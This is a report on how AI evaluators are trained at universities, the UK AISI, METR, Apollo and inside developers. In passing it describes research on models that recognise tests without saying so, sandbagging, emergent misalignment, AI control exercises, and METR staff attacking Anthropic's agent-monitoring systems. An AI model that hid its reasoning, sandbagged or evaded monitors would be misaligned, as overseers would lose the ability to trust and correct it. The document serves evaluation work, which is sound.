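For the capstone project, small teams each designed and carried out an original evaluation study with a mentor. They started before they travelled and presented their progress during the week. The organisers wanted the studies to be of publishable quality. The week also included workshops on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Mason-Williams presented research from AgentGuard, a collaboration with Microsoft Research on making AI agents safer to use. The project studied how differences in models' behaviour affect their results on reasoning tasks. A single standard test can therefore misjudge a model, as can poor elicitation.

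He wrote afterwards that the programme had helped him to see whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure, which he found particularly useful when reviewing other people's research. He was already doing a PhD on AI, and his account appeared on the website of his doctoral training centre, so it is weak evidence about what a beginner would gain. The AI Evaluation Digest, written by several researchers in the field, gave the number of students who reached the final week as "30+". Some of the 40 may have dropped out, or the writers may have been rounding.

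The organisers had described the programme as a pilot and intended to turn it into a full master's degree the next academic year. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a master's or a second edition. The home page invites people to join the next cohort but lists only 2026 dates.

### What other courses ask students to do

Other universities teach parts of the subject for credit. Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025, and the head teaching assistant described it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*. The University of Rhode Island ran a smaller course where students built a benchmark.

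| Course | Main practice | Models | Assessed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, spring 2026 | statistical study of benchmarks | commercial and open-weight models, plus existing test data | validity analysis and debate (15%), prediction contest (25%), final project |
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | repeating published safety experiments | some that students retrain, others that they can only query | one replication, then a paper and a poster |
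| Rhode Island, spring 2026 | building a benchmark | language models, including coding assistants | benchmark project (60%), contributions to the class (40%) |

In a Stanford assignment on validity, students analyse six real claims about AI benchmarks, predict what their classmates will conclude, and then debate the cases. In a contest, they write a program that predicts how models will answer questions the models haven't been tested on. Part of the mark depends on how well the program does on hidden data.

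The Stanford project closest to a dangerous-capability test is Ethan Ho's. He had four models look for security flaws in a web application and in a simulated water-treatment plant, and scored the damage they risked separately from the flaws they found. Models that found more flaws could also do more harm while searching. Ho warns that two scenarios are too few for a ranking. Other students used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, strong models at the time but available to any customer.

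Harvard's course is closer to an apprenticeship, with students learning by reproducing research. Of 274 people who filled in an interest form, about 70 took the course, and roughly half of those were undergraduates. To get in, they had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Halfway through the course, students reproduced one of five suggested papers with a small change, such as a different model or dataset. The teaching assistant thinks replication is a good role for universities because many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and someone should find out when it stops working.

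Harvard reimbursed each final project up to about $500, and most groups spent much less. MATS fellows have far more to spend on computing. Harvard's students also had only about a month for the final project, and several complained that the project started too late.

In the Rhode Island course, each team builds a first task and must then add another on which a model performs differently. If the model did well on the first, the team must find a task the model fails. Other courses could copy this requirement. The class also teaches students to explain a benchmark's results and limitations, a skill that evaluators need and technical courses often neglect.

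Some courses concentrate on attack. *CSCI 699* (2026), a graduate seminar at the University of Southern California, covers attacks and defences for large models and agents. Outside the universities, Graduate School USA's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance Course* teaches US government staff to rank findings by their impact, write them up and retest after a repair. This course is less intellectually ambitious than Stanford's syllabus, but closer to what a client would pay for.

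### Law and policy courses

An outside auditor may also have to check whether a company kept its promises, which is partly a legal skill. Seeligson's *Rewriting the Rules* (2026) profiles a University of Texas programme on AI and law headed by Kevin Frazier. *Building the AI Future* (2025), a Texas Law interview about this work, describes a course planned for the spring that would pair students with AI developers, venture capitalists and nonprofits to analyse open legal questions. Texas Law's *AI Innovation, Law, and Policy* (2026) appears to be the same course. It carries three credits, and students write a paper and give practical guidance to real clients.

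This teaches future lawyers to apply unsettled rules to an actual organisation, but it trains them more to give advice than to audit. Florida State University is more explicit about auditing. According to FSU Law's *AI Governance, Risk Management, and Compliance*, students learn to design, implement and audit a company's policies for managing AI's legal risks. They also study what boards of directors must do and what companies must disclose.

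A graduate of such a course could not build an agent scaffold or judge whether a model was sandbagging. But someone with legal training might know how to check claims that METR has had to take on trust, including which records to request and who inside the company had to sign them. If US states or Congress create independent verification organisations, they will probably need both technical and legal graduates.

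### Teachers who work for developers

The International Programme's list of confirmed teachers includes people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. Microsoft builds frontier models too, and in May 2026 it agreed to let the British and American government institutes test them. Mason-Williams therefore did his project with part of a company whose models independent evaluators may have to judge. The list also includes people from AISI, the EU AI Office and Apollo Research, so participants could hear from evaluators as well as developers.

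Barak, who taught the Harvard course, also had a role at OpenAI. One reader of the teaching assistant's account worried that a course with such close ties to the company would dismiss the dangers of AI that improves itself, which OpenAI hopes to develop. Another replied that the ties were acceptable if the teacher made clear how controversial such work is, and that the bigger problem was the lack of university posts for people who are very worried about AI.

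The students' feedback is more informative. Many praised the guest lectures, but students also wanted, fairly strongly, more time to question the speakers and challenge their assumptions. A few felt that recording nearly every session discouraged frank discussion. Some lecture time would be better used for practice at arguing with a developer's staff, since students may later have to contradict a developer in public.

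### The doctoral route

PhD students can spend years on measurement problems that a course covers in a week. The University of Oxford offers doctoral studentships in technical AI governance for researchers who can work on both AI systems and the rules that apply to them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts the programme, and possible research topics include model evaluation, auditing and interpretability.

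The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative supports only a small number of doctoral students. Its *AIGI Spring Newsletter* announced a plan to support four to eight a year, and its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* welcomed seven. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of about $5.4 million over four years, which also pays for postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Coefficient Giving, under its former name, recommended the grant, and one of its grantmakers has also offered to help other universities copy the Harvard course. University education in evaluation may be independent of the developers, but so far it relies on much the same philanthropic money as the fellowships.

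The main drawback of a doctorate is its length, usually three or four years in Britain. A student who started a thesis on METR's task set in autumn 2025 would have found within a year that the best models had outgrown it. The AI Evaluation Digest describes a preprint arguing that the gap between frontier models and the models in published evaluations is widening, though the Digest's writers suspect that this could be a statistical artefact. The safer thesis topic is a method that will outlast any particular model, such as a better way to tell whether two judges are measuring the same thing.

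Doctoral students also have little access to unreleased models. Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, have called for giving outside testers white-box access, which would let them examine a model's internal workings. Even professional testers often lack this access, and university students have less leverage to get it. Open-weight models are a partial substitute.

Researchers can also train a "model organism", a model with a known trait for others to study. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one built to study models that may recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An AISI programme funded the work, and Daniel Donnelly, who took part, had support from a Max Planck research school in Germany. Researchers can use such a model to check whether a detection method finds a trait that is known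 to be there, but only someone with access to a developer's unreleased model can check whether the method also works on that model.

A student can combine a doctorate with other routes into evaluation. Mason-Williams took the Valencia programme during his PhD. MATS's profile *Benjamin Bucknall* describes an Oxford doctoral student who was until recently a technical adviser at AISI, where he could see how government testers work before finishing his thesis.

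## How do government institutes train their own evaluators?

Government institutes mostly hire people who can already do part of an evaluator's job and let them learn the rest at work. Britain's AISI, now part of the Cabinet Office, is the best-documented case. It does not appear to have published a formal curriculum for new staff, but its job advertisements, free software and accounts from people who have worked there show roughly what recruits learn and from whom.

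### Whom AISI hires

AISI has advertised jobs at several levels on four of its technical teams. *Software Engineer* (2026) was for Core Technology, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* for Model Transparency, *Misuse Red Team* for the team of that name, and *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* for the Alignment Red Team. "Staff" and "principal" are technology-industry titles for people above the senior level.

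| Team | What it does | Levels sought | What AISI looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Technology | builds software and infrastructure for the other teams | junior to staff | production-quality code, Python, clear communication, teamwork |
| Model Transparency | studies whether tests still work on models that recognise them or hide their reasoning | a range, but in practice mostly the second of five pay levels | a visible record of good work; for scientists, hands-on research with language models |
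| Misuse Red Team | attacks the safeguards that stop people misusing models | junior to principal | research with language models, peer-reviewed papers |
| Alignment Red Team | assesses the risk that people lose control of a model | junior to principal | at least one substantial finished project in AI safety or security |

Junior recruits at AISI are rarely beginners. A good programmer with no research experience has the best chance in Core Technology. The Alignment Red Team accepts junior applicants only if they have already designed experiments and analysed the results. Fellowships such as MATS are meant to give people this experience, and AISI names MATS as useful evidence, though not a requirement, for scientists applying to Model Transparency. AISI therefore leaves much of the early training to fellowships and universities.

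AISI also has few openings for junior staff. In October 2026 it listed eight jobs. Four were invitations to express interest, three were for senior or lead posts, and one, on the Alignment Red Team, was an ordinary vacancy that a junior candidate might get. One month is a small sample, but it suggests that newcomers may have to wait for a suitable vacancy.

AISI's selection process is long by technology industry standards. According to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, then complete one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. The assessments include technical interviews and take-home coding tests. According to AISI's advertisement for technical programme managers, applicants for that job take a work test and then discuss it with a current manager.

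AISI also tests for skills that are harder to learn from a coding course. For Model Transparency, it wants people who can direct AI agents and check their output, and scientists who can "poke holes in safety claims". An older advertisement listed "learn through coaching" among AISI's formal selection criteria, alongside knowledge of model evaluations. That criterion makes sense if most of the training happens on the job.

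British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which is slow. In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this process, for another way to hire. The people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission let AISI hire a small number of people outside the usual competition, provided their roles fitted agreed limits and they passed technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored the results and later raised the number AISI could hire this way.

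This probably helps AISI compete for experienced people, but it may help outsiders less. An employer that hires quickly, without a full open competition, tends to hire people its staff already know. The same thing happens at MATS, where a referee from the field improves an applicant's chances. Although interviews can screen out weak candidates, AISI will still miss good ones who never heard about the job.

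AISI pays most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, nearly half the salary (£70,395) is a technical allowance added to the civil-service base salary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted top technical people even though the private sector pays more. Unlike many government employers, AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. But the highest security clearance usually requires at least ten years of recent residence in Britain, so a foreign recruit may be unable to do some of the most sensitive work.

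### How many evaluators AISI has, and where they came from

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, a figure that Britain's AI minister repeated in October (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Some of them build tools or work on making AI safer rather than evaluating models. The institute's total size is less certain. AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an advertisement from the spring, gave around 250 people, and its *Director AISI* gave approximately 200 in June. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave roughly 100, which may count only technical staff.

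AISI says its technical staff come from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", and The Star adds the intelligence agencies. AISI's public pages don't break the staff down by background, so the share who came from developers, universities or fellowships is unknown.

The institute will probably grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it in October, for testing, research and technical standards.

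### How a recruit learns there

Some of AISI's research teams focus on particular risks, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or AI's influence on people, while others work on remedies. Research scientists usually choose the questions and design the experiments, and research engineers build the systems that run them. The Misuse Red Team lets people combine the two roles or switch between them, which would suit a programmer who wants to become a researcher.

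AISI promises Core Technology recruits mentoring and coaching from their manager and the team's technical leads. Direct employees also get five days off for learning, an annual learning allowance, and money for conferences. Five days is not much, so recruits must learn mostly from coaching and the work itself.

AISI also requires 360-degree feedback, in which colleagues at different levels comment on a person's work, and panels from several teams compare the ratings. The deputy director's duties include developing line managers. That may matter more to juniors than the learning allowance, because MATS's Ryan Kidd says employers turn down people who have retrained mainly because of a shortage of managers. But all these promises come from an employer trying to attract applicants, so they are weaker evidence than a survey of recruits a year later would be.

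**Shared software.** New staff work with Inspect, the AISI framework that students already meet at ARENA and in the Valencia programme. Someone from either course should need less time to become useful. In June 2026 AISI also published its Engineering Playbook, which is the closest thing to a training manual that it has made public. AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides an evaluator's infrastructure into five layers:

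- Evaluate: write tests that others can repeat and that allow fair comparisons between models from different companies.
- Isolate: run a model's code where it can't do damage, with stronger containment for riskier tests.
- Connect: route every call to a developer's model through one system, to record it and control the cost.
- Run: give each researcher a machine, data and computing power.
- Scale: host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

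AISI wrote the Playbook for both organisations and individual researchers running their first evaluation, so someone outside government can study much of the same engineering as an AISI recruit. Judging by this outline, though, the Playbook would not teach them which threat to test for or how to explain a worrying result to a minister.

The skills also transfer between employers. Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that a pool of people trained on the same tools would give British testing firms an advantage. But a mistake in a shared framework, or a bad habit it encourages, could affect several supposedly independent testers at once.

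An AISI engineer may work with biologists, security officials or policy staff. In October, for example, AISI was looking for a senior software engineer for its chemical and biological team. A programmer there can build a test of whether a model gives useful laboratory advice, but needs a scientist to judge whether the advice would work. Over time, the programmer should get better at spotting test questions that sound dangerous but reveal little about the model.

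Recruits can also help test models before release. A Core Technology engineer might have to repair Inspect during a test because the developer has just changed the software that connects to its model. Outsiders who practise only on stable, public models seldom have to make such repairs under a deadline.

The Model Transparency team offers more unusual practice. Its staff see reasoning traces from several developers and may review a developer's safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Newcomers can therefore learn to judge private evidence, which is very hard to practise elsewhere without joining a developer.

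Red-teamers also find out whether their work made a difference, because they tell a company how they broke its safeguards and can try again after it attempts a fix. Xander Davies told The Star that he joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He now leads the Misuse Red Team with Eric Winsor.

A recruit's training depends on how well people understand the risk. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, explains in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that developers largely agree on the threat from the misuse of biology and have defences in place, so AISI's staff can attack those defences directly. When AISI started work on AI control, which means limiting the harm that a model could do even if it had bad aims, no developer had such defences. AISI's researchers therefore had one team build simulated defences and another attack them. Recruits to such a team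 learn to design tests as well as run them.

All live practice depends on access that developers can withdraw. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A short gap does little harm to training, but a long one would leave new staff with only public models to practise on.

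### Mentors from developers, and Irving's change of mind

Some of AISI's most senior people learned their trade at developers, and the institute tells applicants that its staff include "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". Irving came from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI.

Irving agreed to join AISI in December 2023 and started the following April. At the time, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside a developer, where researchers had better access to frontier models and could work at a larger scale.

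Irving now calls that "a bad take". He accepts that some research is easiest inside a developer, such as work that needs very large training runs or full access to the inner workings of the newest models. His mistake, he says, was to treat that research as all that mattered. He thinks people inside developers make the same mistake, partly because of culture and groupthink, so their safety teams try a fairly narrow set of strategies. Independent organisations can try others. He also recommends AISI to people early in their careers as a place to do advanced safety work under very good mentors.

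Irving has worked both at developers and independently of them, which gives his opinion some weight. But he was about to start a nonprofit and was openly recruiting for AISI, which gave him reasons to prefer the independent side. His argument is also mainly about where good safety research can happen, not where people can learn to do it, and he did much of his own learning at developers.

AISI's job advertisements suggest a different answer to that second question. The one for software engineers lists work with a world-class research team, "e.g. in a top-3 lab", as helpful experience. AISI and Irving could both be right, since a developer can be a good place to learn without being the only one. The best evidence for Irving's view would be a steady supply of team leaders who had never worked at a developer.

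A recruit at AISI whose mentor came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind may pick up that company's blind spots, as a fellow might, but the mentor no longer works for the company. Teams with mixed backgrounds reduce the problem further, because a former intelligence officer or an academic psychologist is likely to ask different questions.

This kind of apprenticeship also depends on mentors staying. Irving left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and found an alignment research nonprofit, though he planned to keep advising AISI. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Neither left to join a developer, but AISI's newer staff now see less of both. In June, AISI had advertised a salary of £230,000 to £240,000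 for a new scientific head in *Chief Research Officer*. The director who would lead the institute jointly with that person was to be paid £100,000 to £162,500.

### How other governments find evaluators

AISI describes itself as the world's largest government technical team for AI safety and security. If so, every other institute has fewer technical staff than AISI's hundred or so. There is even less public information about how the others train evaluators, but they clearly recruit in different ways.

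In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that has long done measurement research. A recruit there would face many of the same problems as one at AISI in London. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes both institutes working with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses. But federal pay rules limit what the government can offer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that hiring hundreds of permanent specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much and would probably be impossible under existing pay ceilings.

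The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025. Many were lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so this total is not comparable with AISI's technical staff. The Commission hires some technology specialists on fixed contracts and can borrow experts from national governments. It normally requires citizenship of a member state, which rules out many people AISI could hire. However, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and appoint outside experts to help, so its evaluators should depend less on developers' goodwill to get practice.

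Japan and Singapore built their institutes around existing organisations. Japan's is based in a public agency for information technology and works with several ministries, so it can draw on officials who already know how government uses AI. Singapore chose a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, where newcomers learn in something close to an academic research group and may find it easier to publish than civil servants would.

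Britain has helped several of these institutes get started, and some use Inspect, so a small institute doesn't have to invent its own methods. It also means AISI has been training evaluators it doesn't employ.

### What institutes learn by testing together

The European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, compare methods through a network that began in November 2024. Some members have also run the same tests side by side.

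The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in late 2024, testing Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. A later exercise covered ten languages, and people checked an automated judge's scores. In 2025, participating institutes tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The organisers cared more about improving the testing method than about ranking the models.

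Joint testing is good training because it exposes choices that a single team might not notice. If two institutes give the same model the same questions and get different scores, they have to compare prompts, settings, the number of attempts and the marking until they find the cause. An evaluator who has done this once is more likely to write down every setting next time. Evaluators who test in several languages also learn that a judge that works well in English may misread an answer in Kiswahili.

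AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the lessons members agreed on after a meeting in San Diego in 2025. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, report enough detail for others to repeat it, and state how uncertain the result is. Even a team with little money should check for faults, for example by reading transcripts. Headline findings should make sense to non-specialists.

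The network's members left open whether every evaluation should start from a risk model, as AISI's and METR's usually do, and how much detail to publish about dangerous capabilities. They also had no agreed way to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. A recruit who joins these discussions learns which evaluation rules are well founded and which are one institute's habits. Britain, which coordinates the network in 2026, planned to turn the agreed points into more detailed guidance, which a small institute could use to teach its own staff.

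### Fellowships that place people in government

Some technical people enter government through a fellowship instead of a permanent job. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced AI, cybersecurity and policy professionals in US federal offices full time for one year. According to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026), fellows get a competitive salary, help with relocation and money for professional development. Applications closed in July 2026.

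Unlike MATS, the Rapid Response Fellowship takes people who already have the expertise and teaches them how government works by placing them in an office with urgent problems. A fellow may learn to brief officials and handle sensitive information, but will learn to evaluate models only if the office evaluates them. Older American programmes, such as the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress, also place technical people in government offices, mostly to work on policy.

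The Institute for Law & AI wants the US government to be able to bring in many such people quickly during an AI emergency. It argues that permanent staff are expensive, and that AI changes so fast that the most current knowledge usually belongs to people at the technological frontier, most of whom work outside government. Temporary appointments would also let agencies change the mix of skills as threats change. Ordinary federal hiring is too slow for this, so the government would have to prepare the arrangements in advance.

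Many people at the frontier work for AI developers. An engineer who leaves a developer to spend a year in government, and expects to go back, would know a lot about the models but would hardly be an independent evaluator. Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to another organisation, raise the same problem, and AISI advertises secondment as one way to join. A government could keep these people away from their own employer's models, or have them mainly teach permanent staff, who would retain some of the knowledge after the year ends.

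## How do third-party testers train newcomers on the job?

Third-party testers train newcomers mainly by hiring them and putting them to work on real evaluations. METR, the best-documented case, does not appear to run an internship or a formal training scheme, so the evidence comes from how it hires, the work it gives new staff, and their previous experience.

Newcomers to METR learn in a small organisation. It had about 30 staff in April 2026 and shared a building in Berkeley with other AI safety groups, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). METR began as a project inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent at the end of 2023.

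### How METR hires

METR's *Careers* lists five possible stages of hiring: a coding screen, one or more take-home work tests, technical interviews, behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. Most candidates go through some combination of these. METR covers travel and, where visa rules allow, pays candidates for the work tests and the trial.

This should help people who don't know anyone in the field. A well-placed referee helps a lot at MATS, but a candidate who reaches a work test can show the employer their ability directly. From the office trial, the employer can also learn things that a coding test can't show, such as how someone reacts when a run breaks halfway through. But the trial lasts only two days, whereas Neel Nanda spends five weeks watching candidates for his MATS stream.

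Work tests measure what a person can do now much better than how fast that person would learn. An employer that relies on them will therefore tend to pick people who need the least teaching, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to be trained.

### What a new evaluator does

A 2026 advertisement, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, describes the job of running evaluations like the one of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The first duty is to run models on tasks. In practice this often means connecting a new model to METR's scaffold, running it on METR's systems and checking the results closely. The evaluator also:

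- draws graphs and writes up conclusions for different readers, including regulators, the public and the developers' own safety reports
- builds software that makes the next evaluation faster or more informative
- keeps track of several evaluations at once
- deals with contacts at developers and regulators.

METR requires only strong software engineering, speed, and close attention to detail, which includes spotting bugs in transcripts. It lists research judgement, good writing, project management and skill with outside contacts as "nice to haves". So METR will take a good engineer and let them learn the research side at work. MATS does nearly the reverse, so someone who had done both would have most of the skills the job needs.

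A recruit who joined METR in 2026 could help to design a new measurement as well as run an existing one. METR's time-horizon tasks have become too easy for the best models, and the advertisement describes work on a replacement that METR expects to run on models over the following 6 to 18 months. METR was also preparing its first large publication on monitorability, meaning how well overseers can follow what a model is doing. It admits in the same advertisement that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require.

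New staff must also learn to protect other people's secrets, which students working on open-weight models don't have to do. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either incident.

The advertised salary was $286,000 to $503,000 a year. Even the bottom of that range is well above £145,000, the top of AISI's usual technical scale. METR also offers budgets for professional development and for coaching managers, and says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top developers. As a nonprofit, it can't offer shares as they do. Donors make these salaries possible, and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

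High pay gives staff one less reason to leave to join a developer. But an organisation that spends $286,000 or more on a recruit will probably want that person to be useful within weeks, which makes it less able to take on complete beginners.

### How far this is an apprenticeship

METR's newcomers learn by working on live evaluations beside people who have done many of them. Nikola Jurkovic, for example, was hired straight from his undergraduate degree, according to Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder and chief executive. By October 2026 he was the first-named author, with Barnes as a co-author, of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They call this outside review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic still had to judge a developer's private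 claims and agree a public text with that developer, and few jobs outside the companies offer practice at either.

Megan Kinniment followed a similar path. She had held short research posts but, according to Barnes, never a full-time job in technical AI safety. She has since led METR's November 2026 capability study and mentored MATS fellows. Through fellowship mentors like her, METR also trains evaluators it may never employ.

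MATS promises its fellows weekly mentoring, but METR makes no such public promise to recruits, so how much they learn must depend on whether experienced colleagues have time to explain things. Those colleagues may have very little time when a developer has lent them a model for ten working days. METR does not appear to publish how long recruits take to start working independently, or how many leave before then.

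Some people have also been able to practise on METR's problems without working there. In December 2023 METR offered a bounty for difficult tasks to give to AI agents, and invited rough ideas, detailed specifications and fully tested versions. A programmer could learn a lot from building a task to METR's standard, although building tasks is only the first part of an evaluation.

### Where METR's staff came from

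An online argument in 2026 about whether METR really hires newcomers began with a complaint that evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research had absorbed too much of the talent in AI safety. Barnes answered that only two or three of METR's current employees had been in full-time technical AI safety jobs before they joined. She also said that she tracks this when hiring because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work. She later conceded that an earlier wording, which didn't specify full-time jobs, was an overstatement.

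Another commenter recognised about half the names on METR's staff list. The commenter listed fourteen people, including Barnes, who had been around the field for years and would probably have found related work without METR. Barnes then discussed each of them.

She had already been counting Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and Daniel Filan, though she thought Filan was a less typical case. Hjalmar Wijk had joined partway through a PhD in theoretical computer science. Joel Becker had made grants for AI safety projects, but she didn't think that was close to a full-time job. Jasmine Dhaliwal and Kit Harris had not done technical work. She added David Rein, whom the commenter had missed, as the clearest example.

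The total depends almost entirely on the definition:

| Who counts | People this adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases of a full-time technical safety job | Chan, Rein | 2 |
| A less typical case that Barnes had counted | Filan | 3 |
| Cases that Barnes was willing to concede | Barnes, Ajeya Cotra | 5 |
| A case that Barnes was unsure about | Thomas Kwa | 6 |
| Anyone with long ties to AI safety | the other nine on the commenter's list | 15 |

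Barnes's figure of two or three is correct by her own definition, and it supports the idea that METR teaches people a job they have not done before. But many people on the longer list, though new to full-time safety work, already knew the field and some of the people in it. Wijk and Kinniment had both held summer fellowships at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Jurkovic had been active in a student AI safety group at Harvard, and Michael Chen had been a research intern at a Berkeley AI safety centre.

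An unknown engineer may still have a chance. The commenter could only list people whose names they recognized, so the other half of the staff may include more outsiders.

Barnes also compared METR with Anthropic, naming from memory 30 people there who had worked on safety before joining, 21 of them for years at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and nine in universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about roughly two. Comparing raw numbers exaggerates the contrast because Anthropic is far larger, but METR does seem to have relied less on hiring people already trained elsewhere.

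These counts don't measure how many of METR's staff learned their trade at a developer. Only two of the fourteen careers discussed included work for one. Barnes had been a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Chris Painter, now METR's president, had worked there part time as a contractor with her. The commenter's account of Chan's career included years of safety experience but no developer job. Tom Cunningham, who came to METR from OpenAI, wasn't on the list, and METR hired more people from developers in 2026. A tester could therefore get most of its staff from developers without recruiting anyone with a safety background.

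### Apollo, Transluce, Irregular and the contractors

Apollo Research has closer ties to a fellowship, MATS, than METR does. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, traces the organisation's origins to MATS, and Apollo now runs a stream there. The stream lets Apollo watch people do research for three months before deciding whether to hire them, which is a much better test than two days in an office. It also lets some beginners learn Apollo's methods without Apollo having to hire them permanently.

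Recruits at Apollo Research can also learn from written rules. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out some of the organization's daily practices and argues that AI evaluation should model itself on larger, established industries. In accounting, for example, trainees usually spend years on supervised work and professional exams before they can sign off an audit. AI evaluation has no comparable process yet, so a new evaluator's name can appear on a risk assessment as soon as the employer thinks the person is ready.

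There is little public information about how the other testers bring in junior staff. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for studying how AI models behave, and Irregular is a company that specialises in security tests of frontier models. A newcomer at Irregular would probably learn more about cyberattacks than about, say, how to test whether a model is hiding its aims.

Work for contractors such as EquiStamp is narrower still. Someone who builds a benchmark to order learns to write clear tasks and reliable scoring, and the client will soon complain if either is bad. But the client usually decides which risk to test and how to interpret the result. Contracting could be a good way for a programmer to enter the field, provided the next job involves more of these decisions.

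### Working inside a developer

Embedded assessment lets outside evaluators learn from the material that is hardest to study in public. METR tried short versions first. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research reported the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

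The arrangement then became more permanent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

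OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Embedding gives people practice at weighing ambiguous evidence alongside experienced colleagues, as the METR team's first big assessment shows. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both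 sides were unsure what to make of it.

Embedding would be a poor first job, though, because it is more likely to deepen the skills of good evaluators than to turn beginners into good ones. Anthropic's list of what evaluators need starts with expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, also said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess.

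Those evaluators could teach others afterwards, but secrecy limits how much they can pass on. The redactions make it hard for others to learn from METR's work, and White (2026), who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee in December that they also make the work hard for others to check.

The greater worry is that embedded assessors will effectively become insiders. They use the company's equipment, sit in its offices and rely on its staff to explain what they are looking at. After a few months, the company's assumptions may start to seem like common sense. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee, but METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and lack the examiners' legal authority.

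There is some evidence so far that the METR team has remained independent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A team that had adopted Anthropic's outlook would have been unlikely to publish the second finding.

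Better terms for testers have not always given the public more to read. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the lighter October review, which was done under older terms, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they made only minor changes after its comments. In November, Anthropic had no veto but removed most of the most important evidence, probably because the METR team had seen far more that Anthropic had reason to keep private.

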